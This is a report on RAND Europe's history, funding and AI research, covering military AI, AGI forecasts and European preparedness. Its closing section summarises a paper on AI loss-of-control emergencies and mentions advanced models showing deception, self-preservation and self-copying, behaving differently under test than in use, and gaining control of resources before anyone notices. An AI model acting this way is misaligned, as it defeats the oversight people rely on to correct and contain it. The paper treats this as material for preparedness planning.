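# RAND Europe's research on AI governance and AI risk

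## RAND Europe's history, clients, funding and researchers

RAND Europe is a not-for-profit policy research organisation with offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague. It is the European arm of RAND, an American research nonprofit that grew out of defence analysis after the Second World War and now works on most areas of public policy. Governments, EU institutions, armed forces and foundations pay RAND Europe to study questions they have to decide. AI is one of many subjects it covers. The projects it listed in November 2026 include guidance for mental health services on radicalisation, an analysis of survey data on British veterans and a study of brain-computer interfaces.

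RAND Europe's AI research covers military uses of AI, the EU's rules for advanced models, the misuse of AI in biology, and the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. RAND Europe neither sells nor regulates AI systems, so any influence it has comes through officials who read and trust its studies. That trust depends a good deal on who commissioned, funded and wrote them.

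### From Delft to Cambridge

Hans Pung, RAND Europe's president, described its history in a June 2022 speech to its advisory council, and RAND Europe published the speech for its thirtieth anniversary. The organisation opened in 1992 as the European-American Center for Policy Analysis, with its first offices at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. It took the name RAND Europe in 1997. It also bought a transport economics consultancy in The Hague that had a small office in Cambridge. The Cambridge office grew, and RAND Europe consolidated its operations there in 2006. Some accounts place the 1992 start in Leiden, but Pung's is the better guide because he heads the organisation and names the university that housed it.

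Companies House lists RAND EUROPE COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY as incorporated on 2 July 1992, but that date does not mark the founding of RAND Europe, which happened to begin in the same year. The company traded as David Simmonds Consultancy and then, until January 2002, as HCG UK. It then became RAND Europe Cambridge, and it took its present name in 2012. It almost certainly began as the Cambridge outpost of the Hague consultancy.

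RAND Europe opened its Brussels office in 2008 to serve clients in the EU institutions. José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, attended the opening reception and, according to RAND (2008), said that the organisation's research complemented the Commission's push for better and less burdensome regulation. After the 2016 Brexit vote, RAND Europe turned the office into a separate nonprofit association so that it could keep working for clients inside the EU.

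RAND Europe now has three legal entities, according to its website. RAND Europe (UK) CIC, in Cambridge, is a community interest company, a type of limited company that British law requires to serve a community purpose. RAND Europe (EU) AISBL, in Brussels, is an international nonprofit association under Belgian law. Stichting RAND Europe NL is a Dutch nonprofit foundation. Pung heads all three, as president of the UK company and secretary-general of the other two.

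The Dutch foundation has its seat in The Hague. RAND Europe's Dutch office seems to have moved there from Rotterdam between 2024 and late 2025. RAND Europe's *Research Leader*, a job advertisement from 2024, put the office in Rotterdam, but by late 2025 the organisation was advertising posts with The Hague as its Dutch address. *Hans Pung*, a profile on the site of the local business group Cambridge Ahead, still gives Rotterdam.

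### Commissioned studies, gifts and the accounts

Most of RAND Europe's work consists of studies commissioned and paid for by clients, usually government bodies. The client brings a question, and the researchers propose a method and a price, often in competition with other bidders, before doing the research and reporting the results. RAND Europe promises prospective clients independent analysis "tailored to your specific needs", which is useful to them but raises the concern that tailoring could compromise independence. The contracts can be small. In November 2025 the UK government signed a £45,000 contract with RAND Europe for a forum in Brussels on economic security and frontier technology, according to the official procurement site, Find a Tender (2025).

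When a gift funds research, no client sets the question, so the researchers or their managers choose one within the field that the donor wants to support. RAND Europe set up a function for charitable donations and received its first gifts only in 2022. Businesses and nonprofits can also support a project or a whole research centre through its Partners Network. In return, RAND Europe invites them to events and dinners and recognises them prominently as partners.

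The UK company's latest accounts run to 30 September 2025. CompanyTrack's *RAND EUROPE COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY*, a profile on a business data site, lists turnover of £18.61 million and 189 staff for that year. Endole's *Rand Europe Community Interest Company*, a similar profile, covers the previous year. Both compare their figures with 2023, so that year's figures can also be calculated.

| Year to 30 September | Turnover | Employees | Net assets |
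|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £13.62 million | 139 | about −£3.1 million |
| 2024 | £16.33 million | 171 | £2.84 million |
| 2025 | £18.61 million | 189 | £3.33 million |

Turnover rose by about 14 per cent from 2024 to 2025, and by about 37 per cent from 2023 to 2025. Part of the increase from 2023 to 2024 may be due to a change in accounting, because the 2024 and 2025 accounts cover a group of companies and the 2023 accounts do not.

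The last column is more relevant to RAND Europe's tie to its American parent. In September 2023 the UK company owed about £3.1 million more than it owned. According to CompanyTrack, it issued twenty new shares for £6.27 million on 12 October 2023. Its only shareholder is the RAND Corporation. Liabilities then fell by £3.45 million over the year while cash hardly moved, which suggests that much of the money went to clear debts. RAND Europe earns its income from European clients, but its American parent provided the money that repaired the UK company's balance sheet.

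According to the parent organisation's *How We're Funded*, RAND as a whole had revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, excluding subcontracts and research that it started itself. The UK company's turnover is roughly a twentieth of that. US federal agencies supplied about 71 per cent of RAND's revenue, and contributions and foundations together supplied a little under a fifth.

The same page lists clients whose projects came to at least $100,000. The British clients include the Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Home Office, the Cabinet Office, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The EU clients are the EU's drugs agency and four departments of the European Commission, including those for defence industry and for research. The list also includes the Dutch and Danish defence ministries. It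 covers all of RAND and does not separate RAND Europe's contracts from those of the American divisions, though European ministries are RAND Europe's natural clients.

The preface to *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of clients, adding NATO, United Nations bodies, the European Parliament, the EU's defence, cybersecurity and border agencies, and national institutes for AI safety or security. One of these institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, has a contract with RAND Europe on infrastructure. The Brussels association is number 774162031607-78 on the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence EU policy.

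### Who does the AI research

Two research groups do most of RAND Europe's work on AI governance and risk, and they approach AI differently. The defence and security group treats AI mainly as something that armed forces and hostile states will use. It belongs to the larger part of the organisation. *Ruth Harris*, a Delphi Economic Forum speaker profile, describes Harris as executive director for national security and data science, with a team of around 100 researchers. RAND Europe has about 200 staff in all.

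James Black is deputy director for defence and security and European lead for space, according to RAND Europe's *Research Staff*. He led the 2024 study of military AI and works more broadly on deterrence, escalation and strategic competition. According to a SmallSat Europe conference profile, he has worked on classified and unclassified studies for defence and foreign ministries across NATO, as well as for Australia, Japan and Ukraine. Henri van Soest is a senior analyst in the same group. He works on AI governance and the governance of energy and natural resources, and holds a professorship at RAND's graduate school in the United States, according to *Henri Van Soest*, his profile on the OECD's AI policy site.

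The science and emerging technology group is smaller and more civilian. It had 30 researchers when RAND Europe published the job advertisement *Senior Research Analyst/Research Analyst (Frontier AI policy)*. The advertisement asked for people who could build threat models for high-consequence risks and evaluate what AI systems can do, with Python or machine learning experience as a plus. This work differs from interviewing officials and reviewing literature, and the hiring suggests that the group is moving towards technical testing. Shyam Krishna is its research leader for AI policy and governance, according to RegHorizon's *Shyam Krishna*.

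The group publishes much of its AI work under the name of the Frontiers of Technology Hub, which focuses on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. Sana Zakaria, who leads the hub, has a doctorate in molecular biology and neurobiology and works on biosecurity and the overlap between AI and synthetic biology. Her current title is director for emerging technology and resilience, according to RAND Europe's *Frontiers of Technology Hub*.

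The Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies supplies both sides with methods for planning under uncertainty, such as scenarios, horizon scanning and gaming. The technology hub regularly draws on its staff. Erik Silfversten runs the centre and is also a deputy director of the defence group, as the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy notes in *Erik Silfversten*.

The remaining AI researchers work partly for US RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which studies the security of advanced AI systems, their computing and energy needs, and the risks where AI and biology overlap. RAND formed CAST from two earlier centres, one for technology and security policy and one for biosecurity. CAST draws on researchers from across RAND and hires in Europe. Zakaria runs the hub and oversees CAST's Europe-based team, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Sana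 Zakaria*, which uses an older name for CAST. Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, also works for CAST. He studies Europe's role in developing and governing frontier AI and its leverage over the leading AI powers, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Afek Shamir*.

Maximilian Negele led CAST's work on European AI policy and was joint lead author of the AGI report, but has since left. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Maximilian Negele*, he is now a doctoral affiliate there and a founder-in-residence at Forethought, a research organisation, and works on what "middle powers" such as the EU and the UK can do in AI governance. The AGI report shows how little distinction remained between CAST and RAND Europe. Its title page lists Negele under CAST, its contact details give him a RAND Europe e-mail address, and its preface describes both bodies.

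### The dispute over independence

RAND Europe depends on contracts, which gives it a reason to please its clients. A ministry that orders a study chooses the question, reads the draft and may or may not order another. Researchers are also expected to help sell the studies they write. A 2024 advertisement by RAND Europe for defence analysts asked them to help meet the group's "revenue and sales targets", though that proves nothing about any finding. Companies that sell AI are a lesser concern. The technology hub names Microsoft and Salesforce among its recent clients and collaborators, but the private sector accounted for only $2.9 million of RAND's revenue in 2025, well under one per cent.

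The bigger dispute has been about donors to US RAND, above all Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving that has long treated advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. In October 2023 it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He divided the money among a technology policy training programme, the graduate school, a China centre and a fund for research on emerging technology and security, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. In May 2025 RAND received a further $2.5 million for similar purposes, which Good Ventures lists as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to the technology and security centre from which CAST grew, and $14 million for biosecurity. These four gifts alone total $33 million.

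In late 2023 the American news outlet Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI while RAND was receiving money from Open Philanthropy. Critics argue that if a funder convinced of a particular danger pays for a large share of the research on it, governments will hear more about that danger than about others, even if every study is honest.

RAND replies by pointing to its procedures. It reviews the quality of its publications, trains staff on conflicts of interest, screens projects for such conflicts, requires disclosure, and commits to publishing its findings and naming who funded them. Negele and colleagues repeat RAND's central assurance that clients and donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

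These rules are a fairly good answer to the cruder charge, because a donor who wanted a conclusion changed would have to get past reviewers, and readers can see the donor's name. They do less about the choice of subject, which the assurance doesn't cover and where the critics' argument is strongest. Review also has limits when the reviewers come from the same organisation. Negele and colleagues thank Black and van Soest, both from RAND Europe, for detailed review, although 22 others, many from outside RAND, gave input or comments. Black has also done classified work, which cannot be openly published.

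The four gifts went to the RAND Corporation, and Matheny, not Pung, decided how to spend them. The donor criticism doesn't extend to a study that the Foreign Office orders and pays for, though the client's own interest is a concern there. CAST and its partner, the Centre for Future Generations, initiated the AGI report and paid for it from operating income and from philanthropic gifts and grants. Donations also fund much of CAST's other research, so the criticism applies to work that RAND Europe's staff do with CAST about as well as it does in Washington.

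The same complaint has been made about think tanks in Brussels. Journalists at Follow the Money traced at least €115 million of their roughly €350 million in funding to American sources, according to a summary by The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group for fairer lobbying. The French government's Office of the High Commissioner for Strategy and Planning similarly concludes in *Think tanks in Brussels* (2026) that American funders dominate, especially technology companies, and that the European Commission has recently withdrawn some of its own funding. RAND Europe fits this pattern more through its American ownership than through its income, since it sells research to the Commission and to European ministries. RAND publishes its larger donors in a single list for the whole organisation, so anyone who wants to know whether American philanthropy paid for a particular piece of European AI research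 has to check that study's funding statement.

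## Literature reviews and interviews on military AI

RAND Europe's main study of military AI began in March 2024, when the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) asked for a quick survey of the subject. They wanted to know what risks and opportunities military AI might create at the strategic level, where governments decide about alliances, deterrence and war. Most existing research dealt with AI on the battlefield or with non-military topics such as AI safety.

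In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) describe a debate focused on two extremes. Some researchers concentrate on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Others concentrate on threats to human survival, from AGI or from AI combined with nuclear or biological weapons. Black and colleagues take both subjects seriously but think they have drawn attention away from more routine matters such as procurement and logistics.

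The request also served the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy, which aimed to shape global AI developments "to promote security, stability and democratic values". To do this, officials first needed a way to sort those developments.

### Four weeks of reading and interviews

The researchers had four weeks to review literature and conduct interviews. According to RAND's web page for the project, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, they selected about 200 publications from a longlist of 1,500. This was a narrative literature review, which relies on judgement to select publications instead of the fixed rules of a systematic review. They also interviewed 54 people from governments, the UN, NATO, the defence industry, AI companies, universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, and drew on seven outside workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries. They used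 this material to build a framework for classifying the effects of military AI, which they revised in consultation with the two ministries.

### Potential and propensity for advantage

The framework starts from strategic advantage, which an actor has when it is more likely than others to achieve its objectives in a contest, crisis or conflict. The actor is usually a state but can also be an armed group or a company.

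Black and colleagues divide the sources of advantage into *potential* and *propensity*. An actor's potential is its resources, such as its population, economy, geography and armed forces. Its propensity is its ability to turn those resources into influence or military effect, which depends on how well its government works and how dynamic its industry, universities and wider society are. A country with excellent AI laboratories and a defence ministry that can't buy software has high potential and low propensity. The distinction predates the four-week study and comes from earlier RAND research for the British and American defence ministries. RAND's work on strategic advantage drew on twelve historical cases.

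An analyst applying the framework first asks how AI changes an actor's potential, starting with society and the economy and then moving to the defence ministry and its forces. AI might help by predicting equipment faults or reducing the need for live training. It might also expose weaknesses. For example, defence ministries have much less buying power in the AI market than in the traditional arms market, so they tend to accept the terms technology companies set.

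The analyst then examines propensity, which covers how a government makes a strategy, coordinates the people who must carry it out, and acts by diplomatic, informational, military and economic means. AI can help by combining intelligence from many sources or running a plan through repeated simulations. It can do harm if it fails on unfamiliar inputs or an enemy corrupts its training data. Black and colleagues report acute shortages of AI expertise within government, and Jouan, Palicka and Black gave Parliament separate written evidence on AI capacity and expertise in British defence.

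Propensity also includes signalling, the messages that states send each other, deliberately or not, through what they build, deploy and announce. A ministry that boasts about its AI to a domestic audience may alarm a rival state that believes it.

At the international level, AI may shift the balance of power, strain institutions and norms, or change how intensely states compete. The effects differ by type of actor, because superpowers, medium powers such as Britain and small states have different choices, as do democracies, authoritarian governments and armed groups. They also differ by stage of conflict, from alliance-building through deterrence and crisis to conventional war, nuclear war and peacebuilding. Finally, the analyst looks for feedback between levels. In one illustration, weak growth limits British spending on AI, authoritarian states pull ahead, and hostile actors use AI-generated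 disinformation against British institutions and markets.

Black and colleagues use the framework to question the common assumption that whoever adopts military AI first will keep the lead. The first user of a disruptive technology often makes mistakes that others learn from. Russia and Ukraine have quickly copied each other's tactics with commercial drones. A lead may last longer in purpose-built systems such as battle management software, because the algorithms are secret and hard to infer from outside. Even then, better technology may not decide a war. The United States and Britain have had clear technological superiority in every war they have fought since 1945 but have not won all of them.

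### A deepfake in a crisis

Deepfakes, which are convincing audio or video fabricated by AI, are among the authors' most pressing concerns because they could distort military decisions in a crisis. The framework would apply, for example, to a hypothetical stand-off between NATO and Russia over a border region in which a video seems to show a British minister announcing an imminent strike.

The video first affects Britain's potential. Some of the public believe it and panic, financial markets fall, and trust in the government weakens just when the government needs support. It then tests Britain's propensity. Analysts must establish that the video is fake, ministers must agree on a response with allies, and their denial must compete for attention with everything else people are watching. Software that scans open sources for warning signs might help expose the fake, or might treat it as real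 and pass it on.

Signalling is the dangerous step. If Russian leaders believe the video, they may put forces on alert. British leaders then respond to a real alert by raising their own readiness, and exposing the fake may no longer calm anyone. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls this inadvertent escalation, in which a state does not expect its action to escalate a conflict, but the action probably crosses a threshold that its rival cares about.

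The same video would do less harm in peacetime, when officials have days to investigate. It would then be an example of grey-zone activity, which RAND Europe describes in evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee as hostile states blurring thresholds and exploiting gaps in a target's decision making without triggering open conflict. The type of government also matters, because an authoritarian government can block a video more easily than a democracy can. *RAND warns of hostile use of AI deepfakes, risks to privacy, democracy*, a report on the study by the trade publication Biometric Update, emphasises how hard it is for democracies to counter manipulation while protecting privacy and free speech.

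Working through the case shifts attention from the fake video to a government's ability to verify, coordinate and reassure. This helps officials prepare, but it doesn't help them estimate how often leaders would believe such a video or how likely a hotline call would be to settle the matter in time.

### Priority risks and policy tools

Black and colleagues grade their ten priority issues by three levels of impact. A *significant* issue could put a country at a disadvantage in competition below the threshold of war, a *severe* one could put it at a disadvantage in a conventional war, and a *catastrophic* one could cause a catastrophe or an existential threat. The levels do not account for how likely the harm is.

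| Part of the framework | Priority issues |
|---|---|
| National effects | Economic disruption and economic warfare; information manipulation, such as deepfakes; changes in the productivity, size and lethality of armed forces |
| International effects by type of actor | Erosion of the rules-based international order; AI-enabled repression and its export; stronger non-state actors, for example with bioweapons |
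| International effects by stage of conflict | Changes in the balance between attack and defence; effects on escalation; effects on nuclear weapons |
| Long-term trends | The prospect of AGI, including AGI whose goals conflict with human ones |

The three issues in the third row depend on each other. If AI makes attacking easier than defending, each side in a crisis has more reason to strike first. Leaders then have less time to decide, and a state that fears losing its nuclear forces may consider using them early. Black and colleagues find these links especially worrying while superpower rivalry is growing.

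They propose three groups of policy tools. The first would boost adoption, with faster investment in AI across British defence and more protection against accidents and hostile misuse. The second would restrict adversaries, including hostile states, terrorists and other armed groups, through a sustained campaign to slow their use of military AI or make it more expensive.

The third group would shape international governance and includes most of the study's material on arms control. Arms control treaties fit AI poorly because AI is largely software and has civilian as well as military uses. Black and colleagues therefore recommend starting with openness and confidence-building measures, with both allies such as the United States and competitors such as China. They would build broad agreement on norms before seeking binding rules, and would meanwhile use smaller groups of states to address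 the most urgent nuclear and biological risks. They also want research into whether AI could help inspectors verify compliance. They say the ethical debate over autonomous weapons has shown governments why they must introduce such systems responsibly, but add that responsibility includes adopting military AI fast enough to deter aggressors.

These tools can work against each other. If Britain speeds up its own adoption of AI and tries to slow down its rivals, Chinese or Russian officials may doubt its reassurances. Black and colleagues recognise part of the problem, observing that American, Chinese and Russian writers often describe their own country as falling behind and warning that talk of an arms race can feed misperception. They also warn against adopting AI too fast or too slowly, which is sensible but doesn't help a minister decide how fast to adopt it.

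### What the method can support

A fast review with interviews can establish which risks well-informed people worry about and where their arguments conflict, but not how likely those risks are. Black and colleagues often attribute a point to "literature and interviews" without saying how many people made it, so readers can't always tell a common view from one person's. In their chapter on national effects, for example, they cite two interviews to support a passage on AI-driven disinformation, social upheaval and lost trust.

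Their evidence on escalation includes defence wargames, in which participants play out a conflict. They report that games by RAND and others showed how crises could escalate rapidly when players feared that AI gave the other side a decisive advantage, or that hostile AI would attack systems such as nuclear command networks. Wargames are more informative than opinion alone because players have to make choices and respond to an opponent, although they know that nobody will die. The passage doesn't describe how the games were designed, so it supports little more than the claim that such escalation is plausible.

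Revising the framework with the clients probably made it easier for officials to use. It relies on the Ministry of Defence's own definition of AI and on the concept of strategic advantage, which was central to the government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy. But a framework built from its clients' concepts is less likely to challenge their assumptions. It focuses on how Britain can gain an advantage from military AI, and much less on whether Britain would be safer if it held back.

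Black and colleagues acknowledge the limits of four weeks' work. They list deep uncertainty about the effects of AI among their most important findings, and they want others to revise their priorities as evidence improves. They also say that ranking the risks against each other was beyond the study's scope, which fits poorly with publishing a list of priorities. In 2024 they described AGI as largely theoretical and thought that AI systems could not yet match people's ability to make strategic decisions in unfamiliar circumstances. AI has advanced so far since then that neither judgement is a reliable guide to current systems.

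Outside researchers support the general concern about escalation. SIPRI also concludes that AI in non-nuclear forces may shorten decision time and raise the risk of miscalculation. Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) makes the more limited claim that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. The deepfake case fits that description, because deception in a crisis is an old problem that AI makes easier and faster.

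### From the 2024 study to strategic stability

The UK government published RAND's study on its website on 8 October 2024, about a month after RAND did. It labelled the study an independent report, so publication did not make the recommendations government policy. The two ministries planned further work to examine the issues in more detail and inform Britain's strategy for international engagement on military AI.

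The clearest sign of influence is that the FCDO kept paying for research on closely related questions. By autumn 2026 RAND was listing a series of interlinked studies for the FCDO's Strategic Stability Programme. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or escalate, above all with nuclear weapons. The 2026 studies look like the promised follow-on work, but this is an inference, because the programme covers stability in general. The FCDO also takes advice from other organisations. The same programme gives money to RUSI, a London defence think tank, for its project *The Future Euro-Atlantic Security Architecture*.

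One RAND Europe study examines adversarial attacks on AI, which are deliberate attempts to make a system fail, for example by corrupting its training data. The researchers recommend ways to make such attacks less likely and less damaging. The attacks could threaten stability because a military system might misidentify a target or raise a false alarm, and the other side might mistake the result for a deliberate act. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an independent analysis, similarly warns that failures familiar from civilian AI could have lethal and escalatory effects in war.

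Another study covers "novel effector" technologies. An effector is anything that acts on a target, such as a missile, a laser or a jammer. New non-nuclear weapons can affect nuclear stability when they threaten the forces a state would use to retaliate. The same independent analysis describes how widespread sensors could find mobile nuclear launchers, AI could process the intelligence, and precise conventional weapons could destroy the launchers. A state that expected such an attack would have a reason to fire first.

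RAND Europe has also studied for the FCDO how non-nuclear command and control, and the systems that can disrupt it, affect stability. Command and control means the people, procedures and networks through which commanders direct their forces. An attack on a conventional command network could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, particularly if the same network also serves nuclear forces. Earlier, for RAND's *Command and Control in the Future*, a consortium led by RAND Europe wrote four papers in 2023 and 2024 for the Ministry of Defence's concepts and doctrine centre on how command systems must evolve if Britain and its NATO allies are to keep their advantage.

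RAND's project list gives the subjects of these three studies but not their results, though it mentions recommendations on adversarial attacks. The entries are therefore better evidence of what the FCDO wants to know than of how large the risks are.

RAND Europe collaborated on another FCDO project, RUSI's *Contemporary Stabilisation and Security*. RAND Europe's researchers found that AI, biometrics and drones can help governments manage and oversee their security services, but that governments need to involve communities, set strong rules, train staff and consider the risks carefully. The finding concerns everyday uses of AI, which the 2024 team thought were neglected in the defence debate.

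James Black, who led the 2024 study, has since developed its argument in a book chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026). He still expects social, organisational and cultural factors, as well as technical ones, to shape AI's military effects. He focuses particularly on the danger of a race for AGI and on what makes countries competitive in AI, including effective regulation and access to talent, data and computing power. The 2024 team considered the results of military AI uncertain, but Black now argues that it could increase instability unless governments manage it carefully. He wants them to combine military and economic pressure with diplomacy so that competition does not escalate into an unintended war.

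## Policy analysis of advanced AI and EU regulation

In December 2025, RAND Europe published *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It also discusses the race for AGI that concerns Black. Negele and colleagues ask how soon AGI could arrive, how it would change the balance of power and whether Europe is ready for it. They did the research within CAST, part of US RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division.

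### Forecasts and the limits on growth

Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 English-language publications between July and November 2025. Like Black's team, they wrote a narrative literature review, but they explained how they chose their sources, and they kept searching until new ones added little.

The analysis began with existing forecasts, which differ widely. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 25 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by the early 2030s and 50 per cent by the 2040s. In 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in about 50 years, but by late 2024 they gave it even odds by 2031. Heads of AI companies suggested two to five years, though they have an interest in predicting early dates. Formal models gave much later dates. The research group Epoch AI combined several of them in 2023 and got an 8 per cent chance by 2030 and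 a median date in the 2080s.

To check the forecasts, Negele and colleagues looked for anything in computing power, data or algorithms that might stop progress before AGI. Developers had been using about five times more computing power each year to train their largest models. Better algorithms were also halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. Together, these trends increased what researchers call effective compute roughly fifteenfold a year.

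By late 2024, developers were already training on most of the good text on the internet, so a shortage of data looked like an obstacle. Reinforcement learning has partly removed it. A model attempts a hard problem many times, a separate program checks which attempts succeeded, and the model learns from the differences between its good and bad reasoning. The method suits code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it may help less with work that depends on unwritten knowledge.

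Limited electricity could slow the growth of computing. AI data centres may need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Negele and colleagues still expect large increases in computing before 2030, because companies were making great efforts to find power, including reviving nuclear plants.

Algorithms are the hardest to predict, since AI may speed up its own development. The evaluator METR found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, agents would be able to complete month-long tasks by 2031.

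Negele and colleagues found no clear obstacle to AGI, though this does not show that more computing and data will produce it. They concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. This range is their judgement rather than a calculation from the forecasts, and it gives more weight to forecasters than to formal models. They present it as one plausible scenario that European governments should plan for.

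### Hype, definitions and progress since 2025

Some critics say that talk of AGI is industry hype and that investment in AI is a financial bubble. Negele and colleagues cite others who point to rising test scores and revenues, and who note that a technology can keep advancing after a bubble bursts, as the internet did after the dotcom crash. Negele and colleagues also take seriously the argument that AGI may need several fundamental advances whose timing nobody can predict.

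The complaint that AGI is ill defined is harder to answer. Negele and colleagues sort definitions by the work AI must do as well as humans can: AI research, science in general, all cognitive work, or all work including physical labour. Their own definition, "most economically useful cognitive work", is closest to the third. These differences explain why some people think AGI already exists and others put it decades away, but they don't provide a test for when it has arrived. Even "most" could refer to tasks, jobs or the wage bill, and each would give a different date. The vagueness matters less for planning than for forecasting, because AI could disrupt employment or security before it meets any of these definitions.

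AI has advanced quickly since the review ended. Negele and colleagues cited gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a sign of the best models' abilities. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models still fall short of professionals in much everyday work, so AI does not clearly meet the study's definition of AGI. But "or earlier" now looks like the most important part of the forecast, and a government that planned for 2035 would be taking a considerable risk.

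### Three tests of European preparedness

AGI could weaken Europe if other countries controlled it. They could decide who used it and on what terms, and automated labour might let their economies grow faster than others. Economists disagree about how much AI will increase growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects it to add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while others predict growth of well over 10 per cent a year.

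Negele and colleagues begin their assessment of Europe's readiness with *strategic awareness*, meaning how well governments follow and understand advanced AI. They treat Britain as the European leader. AISI, a RAND Europe client, started with £100 million and could hire researchers on terms that the ordinary civil service can't offer. The EU AI Office, which oversees advanced models for the whole EU, started with €46 million and has no mandate for defence or national security. France has formed a consortium of existing institutes, and Germany has no equivalent body. Budgets are a rough measure of awareness, however, and the AI Office can legally require companies to provide information.

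The second test is *competitive position*, and Europe trails on most measures.

| Measure | Europe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI models | 6 to 12 months behind the leaders | Chinese models 3 to 6 months behind American ones |
| Notable models produced in 2024 | 3, excluding Google DeepMind | US 40, China 15 |
| Share of the world's AI computing | About 5 per cent (EU) | US about 75 per cent, China 14 per cent |
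| Share of AI start-up investment, first half of 2024 | About 6 per cent (EU) | More than $35 billion invested worldwide |

The computing shares come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so they are approximate. Even a lag of some months matters commercially, because customers mostly buy the best models. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $10 billion by June 2025, while Mistral, the leading European developer, earned $30 million in 2024. The gap could widen if the leaders use their own models to develop better ones.

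Europe has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and AI companies want access to the EU's 440 million consumers. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use either advantage freely. ASML depends on American technology, Europe depends on the United States for defence and cloud services, and China could retaliate against tighter export controls.

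The third test, the *robustness of policy strategies*, is whether Europe's plans are clear, coordinated and well funded. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, but only about €7 billion of that is new public money. Five planned "gigafactories" would together hold about 500,000 advanced chips in 2027 or 2028, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. Responsibility for AI is spread across Commission departments and national governments, and a single country can veto the tax and budget measures that a larger effort would need.

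### Why the study asks for another report

Negele and colleagues ask the President of the European Commission to commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. They want a lead author with technical credibility and high political standing, a small expert team, a deadline of about six months and a presentation to the EU's heads of government.

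The paper gives three reasons for waiting. First, mistakes would be expensive, since hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changed, and Europe may not have time to try again. Second, AGI would affect economic, social, security and foreign policy together, so separate measures could conflict. Third, the right policy depends on technical details. Europe may need different infrastructure if progress comes less from training larger models and more from running them for longer on each problem.

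Draghi's record supports both sides of the argument. His report changed how EU institutions discuss competitiveness, but a year later they had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, a follow-up to the AGI study, identifies twenty policy options that perform well in five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI improves itself. The EU could start on measures like these while a Draghi-style team worked on the harder choices.

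By September 2026 a group of independent experts had written *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which is close to the document that Negele and colleagues proposed. It concentrates on securing guaranteed access to foreign models, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. No EU institution commissioned or funded the work, which suggests that the Commission had not taken up the recommendation in the form that Negele and colleagues wanted. The Commission has, however, proposed a law on cloud and AI infrastructure to address one part of the problem.

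### Loss-of-control emergencies

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines what governments and companies could do if people could no longer restrain an AI system. Its seven authors include Van Soest and Zakaria of RAND Europe.

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition would exclude a terrorist's use of a chatbot to plan an attack, or a fault in a specialised program that controls railway signals. They consider the risk increasingly plausible because researchers have seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves.

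RAND Europe researchers find that detection is weak because experts don't agree on which capabilities or warning signs matter most. Developers do most of the testing themselves, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Open models are even harder to monitor because anyone can modify them without oversight.

Escalation is also poorly organised. Companies' safety frameworks differ, and no clear threshold determines when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so containment may come too late. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not stop an AI system that has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

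Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, track large computing resources, and consider requiring companies to report risks and incidents. They also recommend that governments protect whistleblowers and help secure the trained parameters of advanced models against theft. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, prepare fast-acting containment measures, and build validated safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe.

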